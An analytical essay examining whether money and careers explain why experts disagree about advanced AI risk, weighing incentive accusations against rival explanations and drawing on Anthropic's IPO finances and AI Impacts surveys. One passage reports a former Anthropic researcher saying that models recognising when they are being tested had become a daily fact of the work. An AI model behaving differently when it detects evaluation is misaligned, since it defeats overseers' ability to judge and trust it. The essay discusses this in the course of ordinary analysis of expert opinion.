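# Do Money and Career Choice Explain Why Experts Disagree About Advanced AI Risk?

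## The accusation of bias and its rival explanations

People who work on artificial intelligence disagree widely about when AI systems will match or exceed humans at most intellectual work, and about how dangerous such systems would be. Some researchers expect these systems within a few years, while others don't expect them for several decades. Some think human extinction is a real possibility, while others dismiss it as science fiction. They can all read the same papers and try the same products, so the disagreement needs explaining, and many of the participants attribute it to money and careers. The suspicion is at least natural, because many of the experts work for, receive funding from or compete with a *frontier company*, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

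### One charge, four targets

AI company staff have been accused of playing down the danger. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, said on a podcast that many people in big companies were "downplaying the risk publicly" (Kumar, 2025, *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'*). Hinton's remark does not mention pay, but a 2024 essay, *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, supplies a financial motive: nearly all company staff, including those who judge whether a new model is safe to release, receive much of their pay in shares, which would probably lose value if the company stopped building.

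Company leaders also face the reverse accusation, that their warnings of danger help sell their products. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (9 October 2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication, argued that their talk of extinction is part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". His reasoning is that a technology capable of ending civilisation would also be capable of routine work such as answering a customer's email.

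Critics also accuse safety researchers and their funders of needing the danger to be real. In November 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public hostility to AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

Sceptics are accused of bias too. In an essay reported by Mind Matters (2026), Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company, attributed scepticism about AI to denial, the first stage of grief, in people afraid of losing their intellectual standing. Saunders, in *Why Higher Education’s AI Backlash Reveals Some of Its Deepest Cracks*, applies a similar explanation to academics, arguing that AI threatens their professional identity and that worries about cheating give them a respectable way to express their discomfort.

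People accused of bias tend to criticize their accusers in return. Emily Bender, an academic critic of the AI industry, replied to Rosenberg in her newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, that opponents of AI reject his premise and are not in denial. She also pointed out how he earns his living. A few months later she told the BBC that the companies' warnings were "unsubstantiated claims of power", as quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

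All four charges could be true, since different people have different interests. But the two against the companies weaken each other. If shares in a frontier company give their owners a reason to call AI safe and also a reason to call it deadly, then owning shares does not predict which they will say. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that AI could kill all humans. Many commentators took this for a blunder or for calculated fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Had he written that the danger was negligible, critics could easily have pointed to his shares. To explain anyone's opinion by financial interest, an accuser has to say in advance which opinion would benefit that person financially.

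### What the incentive explanation claims

The *incentive explanation* is the claim that people hold or state a view because it serves their income, career or status. Suppose an engineer at a frontier company thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. If she had the same evidence but her income and career depended on something else, would she have thought or said something different? The incentive explanation is true of her if she would have, and false otherwise. So it is not enough to show that she has an interest, or even that people with her interest usually share her opinion.

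An interest can affect what an expert believes, or only what she says. If she privately thinks the danger is serious but tells the public it is slight, intending to deceive them, she is lying. If she keeps quiet or gives a milder version because of a contract, loyalty to her team or fear of the consequences, that is *self-censorship*. (The two overlap when a frightened employee says something false.) *Motivated reasoning* affects the belief itself. She weighs the evidence in a way that leads to the conclusion she wants, usually without noticing, and then reports that conclusion honestly. A confidential survey might detect lying and self-censorship if respondents trusted the promise of confidentiality, but it would not detect motivated reasoning, because those respondents already say what they believe.

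*Wishful thinking*, which is closely related to motivated reasoning, means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it to happen. A researcher who longs for AI to cure diseases may expect powerful AI too soon for that reason. A safety researcher whose grant depends on AI being dangerous presumably does not want a catastrophe, but it would suit her to conclude that one is likely. She could therefore be engaging in motivated reasoning, but not wishful thinking.

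The public accusations often mix these. As Kumar tells it, Hinton complained that many leaders know the dangers and understate them, which would be lying or self-censorship. Hinton had some experience of self-censorship himself, having left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about risk, as Fortune (2026) recounts. Rosenberg and Saunders describe motivated reasoning, and Saunders says explicitly that it requires no bad faith. Serazio's claim is about a warning's effect and leaves open why anyone gave it. If a warning helps to sell a product "intentional or not", it would do so even if the speaker believed every word and every word were true.

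David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the fear of extinction cannot be a corporate publicity stunt because it is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic, according to testimony carried by openparliament.ca. This is a good argument that the companies didn't invent the fear, but a weaker one that they haven't found a use for it. Krueger himself acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate.

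The best first-hand description of motivated reasoning in the field comes from Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI. *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) describes how he read a 2019 book on the loss of control over advanced AI and followed the arguments intellectually, but went on feeling good about his research and "somehow looking the other way" when it came to catastrophe. He blames the wish to think well of oneself and one's life's work, rather than money, for making reassuring arguments attractive. His account is candid and plausible, but he wrote it after changing his mind, when his earlier confidence already looked like an error to be explained. ChatGPT had also appeared in the meantime and surprised him, and that alone might have changed the mind of a person with no self-image to protect at the same moment.

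None of this yet addresses whether AI is dangerous. A speaker's motives matter for *testimony*, a claim that listeners accept because of who makes it, without checking the reasons. They matter much less for an *object-level argument*, an argument about AI itself that anyone can inspect, regardless of who offers it.

### Four other ways to get the same pattern

Suppose that opinion does vary with employer. Interests would produce that pattern, but so would at least four other things.

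One rival explanation is *sorting by belief*, in which people choose jobs that fit what they already think, so workplaces come to differ although nobody has changed their mind. Anthropic has a reputation for being more cautious than its rivals, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes, so a graduate who already fears advanced AI has more reason to apply there than a classmate who finds the fear silly. Departures sort people too. Suppose that at a company of ten, four employees put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and six put it at 2%. The average is 9.2%. If two of the worried four resign, the average falls to 6.5%, and an outsider comparing the two figures might wrongly conclude that the company had persuaded its staff to worry less.

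Employees may also have *private information*, meaning evidence that outsiders lack, such as results from unreleased models. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, told Axios that models recognising when someone is testing them had become "just a daily fact" of the work. A professor who has only read about such behaviour might reasonably worry less than a researcher who sees it every day. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic employee, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Private information could explain this pattern if senior people see more of the evidence, but so could sorting, if worried people stay longer or are promoted more often. The pattern is also only one employee's impression of his colleagues.

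Influence from colleagues is a more ordinary explanation. A new recruit who hears at lunch every day that superhuman AI is three years away will probably come to find that plausible, even without owning shares or seeing secret results. Outsiders have noticed how close-knit the AI safety community is. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra compares the suspicion it arouses to what people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Colleagues can influence opponents of AI just as strongly. May observes that it is natural, and probably rational, for knowledge workers who oppose AI to adopt criticisms that the people around them endorse. It is rational because other people's agreement is some evidence, but a newcomer who counts forty colleagues' opinions separately will greatly overestimate that evidence if they all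 took the opinion from the same two people.

Finally, people may mean different things by the same answer. Surveys often ask the *extinction question*, which is how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. One respondent might count a comfortable world in which machines make all the important decisions as disempowerment while another might not, so they could agree on every detail of the future and still give very different numbers. The figures that circulated after Coxon's resignation have this problem. Axios lists Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade, Hinton's 10% to 20% for extinction with no date attached, and a 25% chance from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that things go "really, really badly". Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined the company's board that same month, expects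 a permanent loss of control *if* people build superintelligence without better methods of keeping it in line, which is not an estimate of how likely they are to do so. Axios adds that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty. If people at one workplace use the number that way and people at another use it only for a worked-out forecast, opinion will seem to vary with employer even if the only difference is in how they use the number.

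### Soon is not the same as dangerous

A *timeline* is a person's estimate of when AI will match or exceed humans at most intellectual work. It doesn't determine how dangerous that person thinks AI will be. An engineer can expect such systems within three years and think existing training methods will keep them obedient, while a philosopher can expect them in sixty years and think they will kill everyone, because she doubts that anyone will ever learn to control them.

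The two beliefs, about timing and control, affect each other. Bengio changed both in 2023. First he shortened his timeline from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Then he read the safety literature and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable. The shorter timeline made the question of control urgent but didn't settle it, so a reader could accept his dates and reject his view of control. According to GZERO Media, Bengio and Yann LeCun, the AI researcher long associated with Meta, also disagree separately about when the risk will arrive and whether industry can contain it, though Bengio maintains that they agree the risk is possible.

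Anyone who suspects bias has another reason to consider beliefs about timelines and danger separately, because an interest may influence one and not the other. A frontier company's shares presumably do better when investors expect powerful AI soon, but the accusers disagree about whether they do better when investors expect it to be deadly. So if company staff turned out to have shorter timelines than professors, that might fit the incentive explanation for timelines, but it would not explain the staff's views on danger.

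### Before, during and after a job

Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more probable under that explanation. The standard measure is the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If sincere and insincere executives would both warn of extinction eight times in ten, the ratio is 1, and a warning is not evidence for or against sincerity.

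A single dramatic episode is often about as likely under the accusation of bias as under its rivals, which gives it a likelihood ratio close to 1. Coxon left Anthropic after about four months, two months before his shares there would have vested, and told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from talking up the company's value. That counts against the accusation that he was advertising Anthropic for his own profit. But he still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and a post with more than 100 million views brings a kind of status. His resignation is also what we would expect if people sort into and out of jobs according to their beliefs. It also fits explanations based on private information, given what he says he saw, and on the influence of colleagues, since he had spent some three years among people who, by his account, earnestly believe that AI could kill everyone.

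It would be more useful to know what the same person thought at several points in a career. The table lists what we would expect to see if each explanation were true. The incentive explanation has two rows because an incentive that changes beliefs leaves different evidence from one that changes only statements.

| Explanation | Before the job | During the job | After the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives, through motivated reasoning | No lean towards the employer's interest, until the job is in prospect | Private and public views both move towards the opinion that pays, and further where more is at stake | Views drift back once the stake has gone, but not while the person still holds shares |
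| Incentives, through lying or self-censorship | Private and public views agree | Public statements move; confidential answers stay put | Public statements return to the private view once contracts and stakes lapse |
| Sorting by belief | The view is already there and predicts which job the person takes | Little change | Little change; those whose views no longer fit are the likeliest to leave |
| Private information | Views resemble those of similar outsiders | Views move, in either direction, after the person sees unpublished results | The new view lasts, and outsiders move towards it if the results come out |
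| Influence from colleagues | Views resemble those of the previous circle | Views drift towards those of close colleagues, whichever opinion pays | Views drift towards those of the next circle |
| Different readings of the question | Answers depend on the wording | Workplaces differ, but the gap shrinks when the question fixes the outcome, the date and the conditions | Answers may change with a new circle's usage while expectations stay the same |

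Some of the rows are hard to tell apart at a given stage. If someone leaves a frontier company and her beliefs stay the same, either sorting or private information could explain it, and only a record of her views from before she joined would show which. Motivated reasoning and the influence of colleagues both change opinions during a job. Separating them requires studying people whose financial interests and colleagues push them toward opposite views, such as members of a frontier company's safety team who hold valuable shares and work with worried colleagues.

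## What each group stands to gain from its view

To predict someone's opinion from their financial interest, we need to know which opinion pays them more and by how much. Income alone is a poor guide. A researcher who earns $600,000 and would earn the same with the opposite view has almost no financial reason to prefer either, while one who would lose her entire $100,000 income by changing her mind has a strong financial reason to keep her view.

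### Frontier-company staff

Anthropic's employees have the best-documented interests, because the company had to disclose its finances before it first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83 a share, its 5,300 or so employees held about $232 billion, an average of roughly $44 million each, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. Anthropic didn't disclose individual holdings, which vary widely, so two firms used models to estimate them. Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimates that 96% of staff hold more than $1 million and about 600 people hold more than $100 million, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have $1 million or more, but it assumes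 a lower share price and counts only *vested* equity, which employees keep if they resign. Anthropic has also offered equity outside scientific roles. Its 2024 advertisement for an assistant to manage executives' calendars described equity as a major part of the pay, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

Staff can't collect all of this at once. On 30 September they had paper gains of $119 billion on their share options, of which $73 billion had vested. They would generally have to stay at the company to collect the other $46 billion. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and up to another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. That leaves more than half of a typical holding tied to the share price for now.

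OpenAI's stock awards average about $1.5 million per employee, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. In August 2026 the company bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). OpenAI should go public in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The Chinese report adds that Anthropic's staff sold fewer shares earlier in the year than investors had wanted to buy, possibly because they expected a better price after the company went public. An employee who was sure of a catastrophe within a few years would have had little reason to wait, but one who put the chance at 10% might still have waited.

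People with these holdings stand to gain from the belief that powerful AI will come soon. Gerry Tsoukalas, an Oxford professor, told Newsweek that Anthropic must now grow into a valuation that "assumes it wins at absolutely everything" (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). Slow AI progress would make it very hard for Anthropic to justify that valuation.

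An employee would lose a lot by concluding that AI is so dangerous that her company should stop. She would lose much less by concluding that the danger is real but that her employer handles it better than its rivals, and that opinion might even help her career at a company known for caution. Some staff say they would accept the larger loss. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Nobody had offered him that trade, so his statement is weak evidence of what he would do.

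Most employees' public statements affect their wealth less than these sums suggest. An engineer with $10 million in shares would lose $100,000 if the price fell by 1%, but her opinion will hardly ever move the price that much. Her salary and unvested shares do give her a reason to stay, and staying is easier if she thinks the work is good. So we should look for money's influence on what she finds comfortable to believe at least as much as on what she says in public.

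A company's safety researchers also have a commercial interest, because their work on getting models to follow instructions makes the models easier to sell. A writer for the online magazine Reboot argues that the field is mostly solving the ordinary problem of building a product people will pay for. If so, a safety team can be commercially useful whether or not its members expect a catastrophe.

### Company founders

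Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds between 231 million and 244 million shares (Gerut, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*, 2026). A one-dollar change in the share price changes each founder's wealth by at least $231 million. At the offer price, each stake was worth about $19.9 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion (Associated Press, *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B*, 2026).

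Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledges aren't legally binding, and a founder who fulfilled hers would still have about $4 billion at the offer price. She would also keep her power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, the founders jointly control 50.1% of the vote on most matters through a special share that carries no right to profits. Giving away their money is therefore not evidence against the accusation, made by some critics, that founders care mainly about status and control.

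Anthropic has tried to limit the influence of money on its decisions by setting up a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of the board. But the founders and employees, who own a great deal of stock, can together overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Like their staff, founders gain when investors expect powerful AI soon. Whether they gain from talk of danger is much less clear, because they address several audiences. An investor may take "this could kill everyone" as proof that the technology is powerful, while a bank's compliance officer may take it as a reason not to buy. Talented recruits may want to work for someone who takes the problem seriously, and a legislator may decide to write a law. That law might burden small rivals more than the founder's company, or it might forbid the company's next model.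 A founder who cared only about money could therefore reasonably choose either to warn or to reassure.

### University researchers

Professors seldom own large stakes in frontier companies, but they can gain grants, access to computing power, consulting work and future jobs for themselves or their students. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined AI faculty at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. This doesn't show that the money changed anyone's mind, since companies may prefer to fund people who already agree with them. Industry pay may also matter to academics who never take an industry grant. NDTV Profit reports that Mark Zuckerberg offered senior researchers at rival companies packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars,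 and some professors could plausibly compete for jobs in the same market.

These interests favour different opinions for different academics. A professor whose laboratory depends on a technology company has a reason not to call its products deadly, while one who applies to a safety foundation has a reason to find them alarming. On timelines, a specialist in a method that the companies have abandoned would benefit if today's models stalled, while a colleague who works on those models would benefit if they kept improving. Treating academics as a disinterested control group, or as a group with one shared bias, ignores where each person's money comes from.

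### Safety nonprofits, and the quarrel over MIRI and Mechanize

People who work at safety nonprofits are paid to study or reduce a danger, so their jobs depend on donors taking it seriously. They also benefit if donors think the danger is near, because donors can put off funding work on a problem they don't expect until 2090.

How strong that interest is became the subject of a long argument in late 2025. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attacked the case made by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI. When a reader copied the essay to the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader accused them of motivated reasoning. A third replied that the logic "cuts both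 ways". By his account MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and the money would probably dry up if they announced that the risk was extremely low. (As a US charity, MIRI has to list its leaders' pay in public tax returns, while Mechanize, a private company, does not have to publish the value of its founders' shares.)

Other readers answered with comparisons. Soares used to be a software engineer at Google and Microsoft and could probably earn more by going back. A researcher on OpenAI's team for severe risks starts at $310,000 to $460,000, and one commenter guessed that equity adds another $500,000. If Mechanize succeeds, Barnett will probably be a billionaire. These comparisons are more useful than the bare salaries because they help show what each person would gain or lose by changing his mind. If Soares could earn more in industry, his salary gives him no reason to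 hold on to his opinion. The same may not be true of everyone at MIRI, since a person whose whole reputation rests on predicting doom might struggle to find equally well-paid work after renouncing the prediction. The forum's readers disagreed about whether Yudkowsky could.

Yudkowsky said that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, separately from his MIRI pay, partly so that he would feel freer to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's mission sharply twice. One of the Mechanize founders conceded that he stood to profit far more than Yudkowsky, but said he had argued publicly against AI risk since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. He thought that friends and colleagues influence opinion far more than money does. If both men's accounts are accurate, neither formed his view for the money now at stake, though either might still find it hard to give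 up that view.

Even a generous nonprofit salary is small compared with what company staff hold. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, pays some senior researchers up to $450,000 a year, according to the same discussion. A researcher on that salary would need about 98 years to earn the $44 million that the average Anthropic employee held at the listing. New recruits to Anthropic are unlikely to get anything near that average, because much of it comes from cheap early shares. Still, a qualified person who wanted only money would have little reason to choose a nonprofit.

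The Anthropic founders' pledges could give the safety nonprofits that receive the money a financial stake in Anthropic, a company that some of them think should stop developing advanced AI. Fore puts the promised gifts at more than $100 billion. If only 1% went to AI safety, that would be more than $1 billion.

### Professional critics and founders of rival companies

Critics who write for the public gain attention and earn money from book sales, newsletter subscriptions and speaking fees, though they rarely disclose how much. Emily Bender co-wrote *The AI Con* (2025), and Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the same year. Writers on either side can't easily abandon a confident thesis once it is on a book's cover. Having an audience gives sceptics a reason to keep finding AI overrated and talk of extinction silly, and it gives those who predict extinction a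 reason to keep predicting it.

Founders of rival companies have more ordinary commercial interests. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, notes that Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. LeCun has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and his company is developing an alternative. He gains if investors expect language models to stall and his alternative to reach that level sooner. Calling AI safe also suits him, since he wants to sell it. But he held these opinions at Meta, before the company existed.

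### Do warnings sell the product?

Michael Serazio and Bender argue that warnings about AI serve as marketing, and their argument is strongest when it doesn't depend on anyone lying. If customers, investors and recruits want to back the most capable system, companies whose leaders sincerely warn of danger will attract more money and attention than those whose leaders don't. The timing also looks suspicious. Three days after Anthropic confidentially filed for its public offering in June 2026, it announced that it was on a path towards AI that improves itself, and company officials called for a way to slow or pause development. Less than a week later, OpenAI's leaders published similar plans, and the company said the same day that it had filed too.

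But these announcements combined a claim about self-improving AI with a warning about its dangers, and only the first obviously helps to sell shares. A company can advertise self-improving AI without mentioning loss of control, let alone extinction. Anyone who makes the charge has to explain why adding the danger would sell more shares.

Anthropic's prospectus suggests that the company did not think talk of doom would attract investors. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played the danger down "quite a lot", while presenting self-improvement as central to the business plan. The filing does discuss catastrophe as a cost. Anthropic told investors that the damages from a "catastrophic AI-related incident" might be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic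 AI Incident*. If the company thought talk of doom attracted investors, I would expect it to say more about the danger when asking them for $81 billion. However, lawyers write these documents cautiously, and warnings that don't attract investors might still impress customers or recruits.

### Do warnings keep out competitors?

The regulatory-capture charge is that frontier companies encourage fear to get laws that shut out their competitors. It is based on a model from the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and this gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers made money from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close.

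In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared sincere safety campaigners to the Baptists who supported Prohibition, and AI executives to the bootleggers who profited from it. He argued that the executives would profit from rules that protected a small cartel from start-ups and freely available models. He added that some of the apparently sincere campaigners are paid to worry. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, so he has an interest in opposing such rules.

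The economics behind the charge are sound. Suppose a law requires $50 million of safety tests before a company may release a model. Anthropic, which raised $81.3 billion in its offering, could easily pay for them, but a start-up with $50 million in the bank would have to close. An agreed slowdown might help the leading companies even more, because it would spare them an expensive race and keep them ahead. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. A bootlegger would ask for that, but so would a sincere person who believed that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful.

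Even if executives are bootleggers, it doesn't follow that AI is safe. The bootleggers' profits didn't affect whether Sunday drinking was harmful. The bootlegger model explains why a coalition might pass a law, but the law could still be a good one.

### Alexander's reply

Alexander, who has long been sympathetic to AI safety, calls all such stories "clearly false". He gives three reasons: experts without company ties are just as worried as those with them, company leaders were worried before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

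To support the claim about unaffiliated experts, he cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. This is good evidence that people can worry without owning company shares, but showing that they worry as much as company staff would require comparing the two groups.

Alexander's individual examples vary in strength. He says that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, a few sentences after saying that Hinton quit his job at Google in 2023. Hinton had worked there for about ten years and became alarmed before he left. He is better described as an insider who left in order to speak, so his case shows that someone can develop these fears against his employer's apparent interest, but not that he developed them independently of the industry.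 Bengio is a stronger example because he made his career at a university. Alexander also lists people who resigned from frontier companies, but one of them, Paul Christiano, had joined a frontier company's board the month before the essay appeared.

The claim about company leaders is stronger. Alexander shows that Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. This applies David Krueger's point about the age of the fear to one man, and it has the same limit, because Amodei may still repeat a sincere belief more loudly when it is useful. Alexander also describes two men at OpenAI who took opposite sides, which counts against the view that an employer's interests settle its leaders' views. In 2017 an adviser whom Amodei had hired proposed that AI developers should cooperate to avoid an arms race, while Brockman, by the adviser's account, kept asking how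 OpenAI would raise money and win.

Whether a plot would be dumb depends on how much warnings hurt a company, and the evidence since Alexander wrote doesn't entirely support him. After a September full of talk about extinction, Anthropic priced its shares above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed 17% higher on the first day. The price might have been even higher without the warnings, but they clearly didn't ruin the sale. Still, they gave legislators and customers reasons to be nervous, so I think a purely commercial adviser would have called them risky. Companies do sometimes run foolish campaigns, so even if a plot would be dumb, that is only modest evidence that there wasn't one.

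### Explaining either opinion equally well

If a critic thinks a founder corrupted by money is as likely to warn about AI risk as to reassure people about it, the critic can attribute either statement to money and so learns nothing from which one the founder makes.

Suppose instead that the critic predicts that a corrupted founder will reassure the public 90% of the time and warn it 10% of the time, while an uncorrupted founder will do each half the time. A reassurance then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8, which modestly supports the claim that the founder is corrupted. A warning has a ratio of 0.1 to 0.5, or 0.2, which counts heavily against it. If the critic treats reassurances as evidence for his claim, he must also treat warnings as evidence against it.

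Critics of frontier companies can test the incentive explanation using timelines. Finding that company staff expect powerful AI later than similar researchers elsewhere would seriously weaken it. To test it on views about danger, critics must also specify which audience a speaker is addressing and whether that audience rewards alarm or reassurance.

Comparing employees of the same company who have different financial stakes would be a better test. Anthropic's options from 2023 and earlier had an average purchase price of 52 cents, while a recruit who arrived shortly before the listing had missed nearly all of the rise. Two such people may work on the same team and see the same unpublished results. If money shapes belief, the early employee's opinions should have moved further towards the profitable answer as her shares rose. The test has to measure how much each person's opinions changed,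 because people who joined a small, safety-minded company in its first years probably had unusual opinions to begin with.

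## Surveys of AI researchers by employer

Existing surveys of AI researchers allow a much rougher test of the incentive explanation than comparing early and late recruits at one company would. They collect the opinions of thousands of people who publish AI research, and in a few cases the survey teams have compared people in industry with people at universities. If industry pay strongly influenced what researchers believe about danger, these comparisons should probably show at least a small difference between the two groups.

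### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report on their October 2023 survey. They invited people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered most of them $50 to take part. They emailed 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The answers are dated because AI has advanced so much since then, but they are still useful for comparing employers because everyone answered in the same few weeks.

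The median answer to the extinction question was 5% among researchers in both industry and academia. This counts against the view that industry pay leads researchers to underestimate the danger. If pay had led industry researchers to halve their estimates, and they would otherwise have agreed with the academics, their median should have been about 2.5%. The survey could miss a smaller effect, because people favor round numbers when they guess at probabilities. A researcher whose estimate fell from 6% to 5% might well write 5% in both cases. Equal medians can also hide sorting by belief, since researchers moving to jobs that suit their opinions may offset the effect of jobs on opinions.

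The team also asked respondents to imagine that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability among five outcomes for humanity. The median for an extremely good outcome was 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia, and the median for an outcome that was good on balance was 30% and 25%. Industry researchers were therefore a little more hopeful than academics, though both groups gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. This loosely fits the incentive explanation, since people who build AI for a living would like to think it will do good, but it fits equally well with hopeful people choosing to go into industry.

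Other differences mattered more than the employer did, and so did the wording of the question.

| What differed | Median answers to the extinction question |
|---|---|
| Academia or industry | 5% and 5% |
| Little thought about the subject, or a lot | 5% and 9% |
| Degree from North America or Europe, or from Asia | 5% and 10% |
| Extinction from AI in general, or from losing control of AI | 5% and 10% |

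The bottom row is odd because people asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave higher answers than people asked about extinction from AI in general, which includes losing control. Nobody had to contradict themselves to produce this result, since the two versions went to different people. But if a few extra words can double the median, many respondents probably had no settled estimate before the survey.

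Differences in who responded could also bias a comparison like this. In the 2025 peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates, but industry researchers were only 61% as likely to respond as invitees in general. That makes the sample more academic than the field. It distorts the comparison between employers only if the link between people's views and their willingness to respond differs between industry and academia. For example, worried company staff might avoid surveys out of loyalty, while worried professors answer them eagerly. The industry median would then be too low, and the true industry figure would be above the academic one, the opposite of what people who accuse companies of complacency expect.

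The 2023 survey is less helpful on timelines, where the incentive explanation makes its clearest prediction, because Grace and colleagues describe no comparison by employer. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those with a first degree from Asia expected this 11 years earlier than the others, while years in the field and number of citations made no significant difference. People asked to name a date for a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the answers of people asked to give probabilities for fixed dates implied 34 years. A financial interest might easily influence opinions this loose, but a colleague or a newspaper article could do so just as easily.

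### Do people worry because they have thought about it?

The most striking difference in the 2023 survey is between respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and those who had thought about them only a little. Of those who had thought a lot, 71% gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought a little.

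Grace and colleagues do not conclude that anyone who studies the question properly will end up worried, because worry may also make people think about it more. An engineer might read one frightening article and then twenty more. By the time she takes the survey, she has thought about the subject a great deal, but her fear came first. On the same day, respondents reported both how worried they were and how much they had thought about the subject, so the survey can't show which way the influence ran.

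The 71% is also hard to believe. The same appendix gives 5% as the median chance of an extremely bad outcome among people who had thought more. If 71% of them had put the chance above 10%, the median would also be above 10%, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. The extinction question is safer to use, and it shows a much smaller gap, with medians of 9% and 5%.

Severin Field (2025) found a similar pattern with knowledge in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. Those who were least concerned about AI safety were also the least familiar with its basic concepts. Familiarity is therefore an alternative to money as a predictor of opinion. If staff at a frontier company turned out to be more worried than professors, it might be because they hear more arguments about safety at work, and professors who heard the same arguments might come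 to share their concern. But Field's result has the same problem with cause and effect, since people seldom learn the concepts of a risk they don't believe is real.

### The December 2024 wave

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Scott Alexander cited this survey to show that unaffiliated experts are worried. The 1,489 people who answered the extinction question gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

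The median answer doubled in about a year, but researchers' fear may not have grown that much. The mean was already 16.2% in 2023 on the most widely asked version of the question, and a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few people in the middle change their answers. The respondents may also have differed from those in the earlier survey, because only about a tenth of the people contacted took part this time.

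The range of answers is more informative than the median. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, as Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. These figures pool all employers, so they can't show whether industry and academia moved together after 2023. But the 2023 answers were also widely spread even though the two groups had the same median, so most of the disagreement among researchers must lie within each group, and knowing that someone works in industry hardly helps predict her answer.

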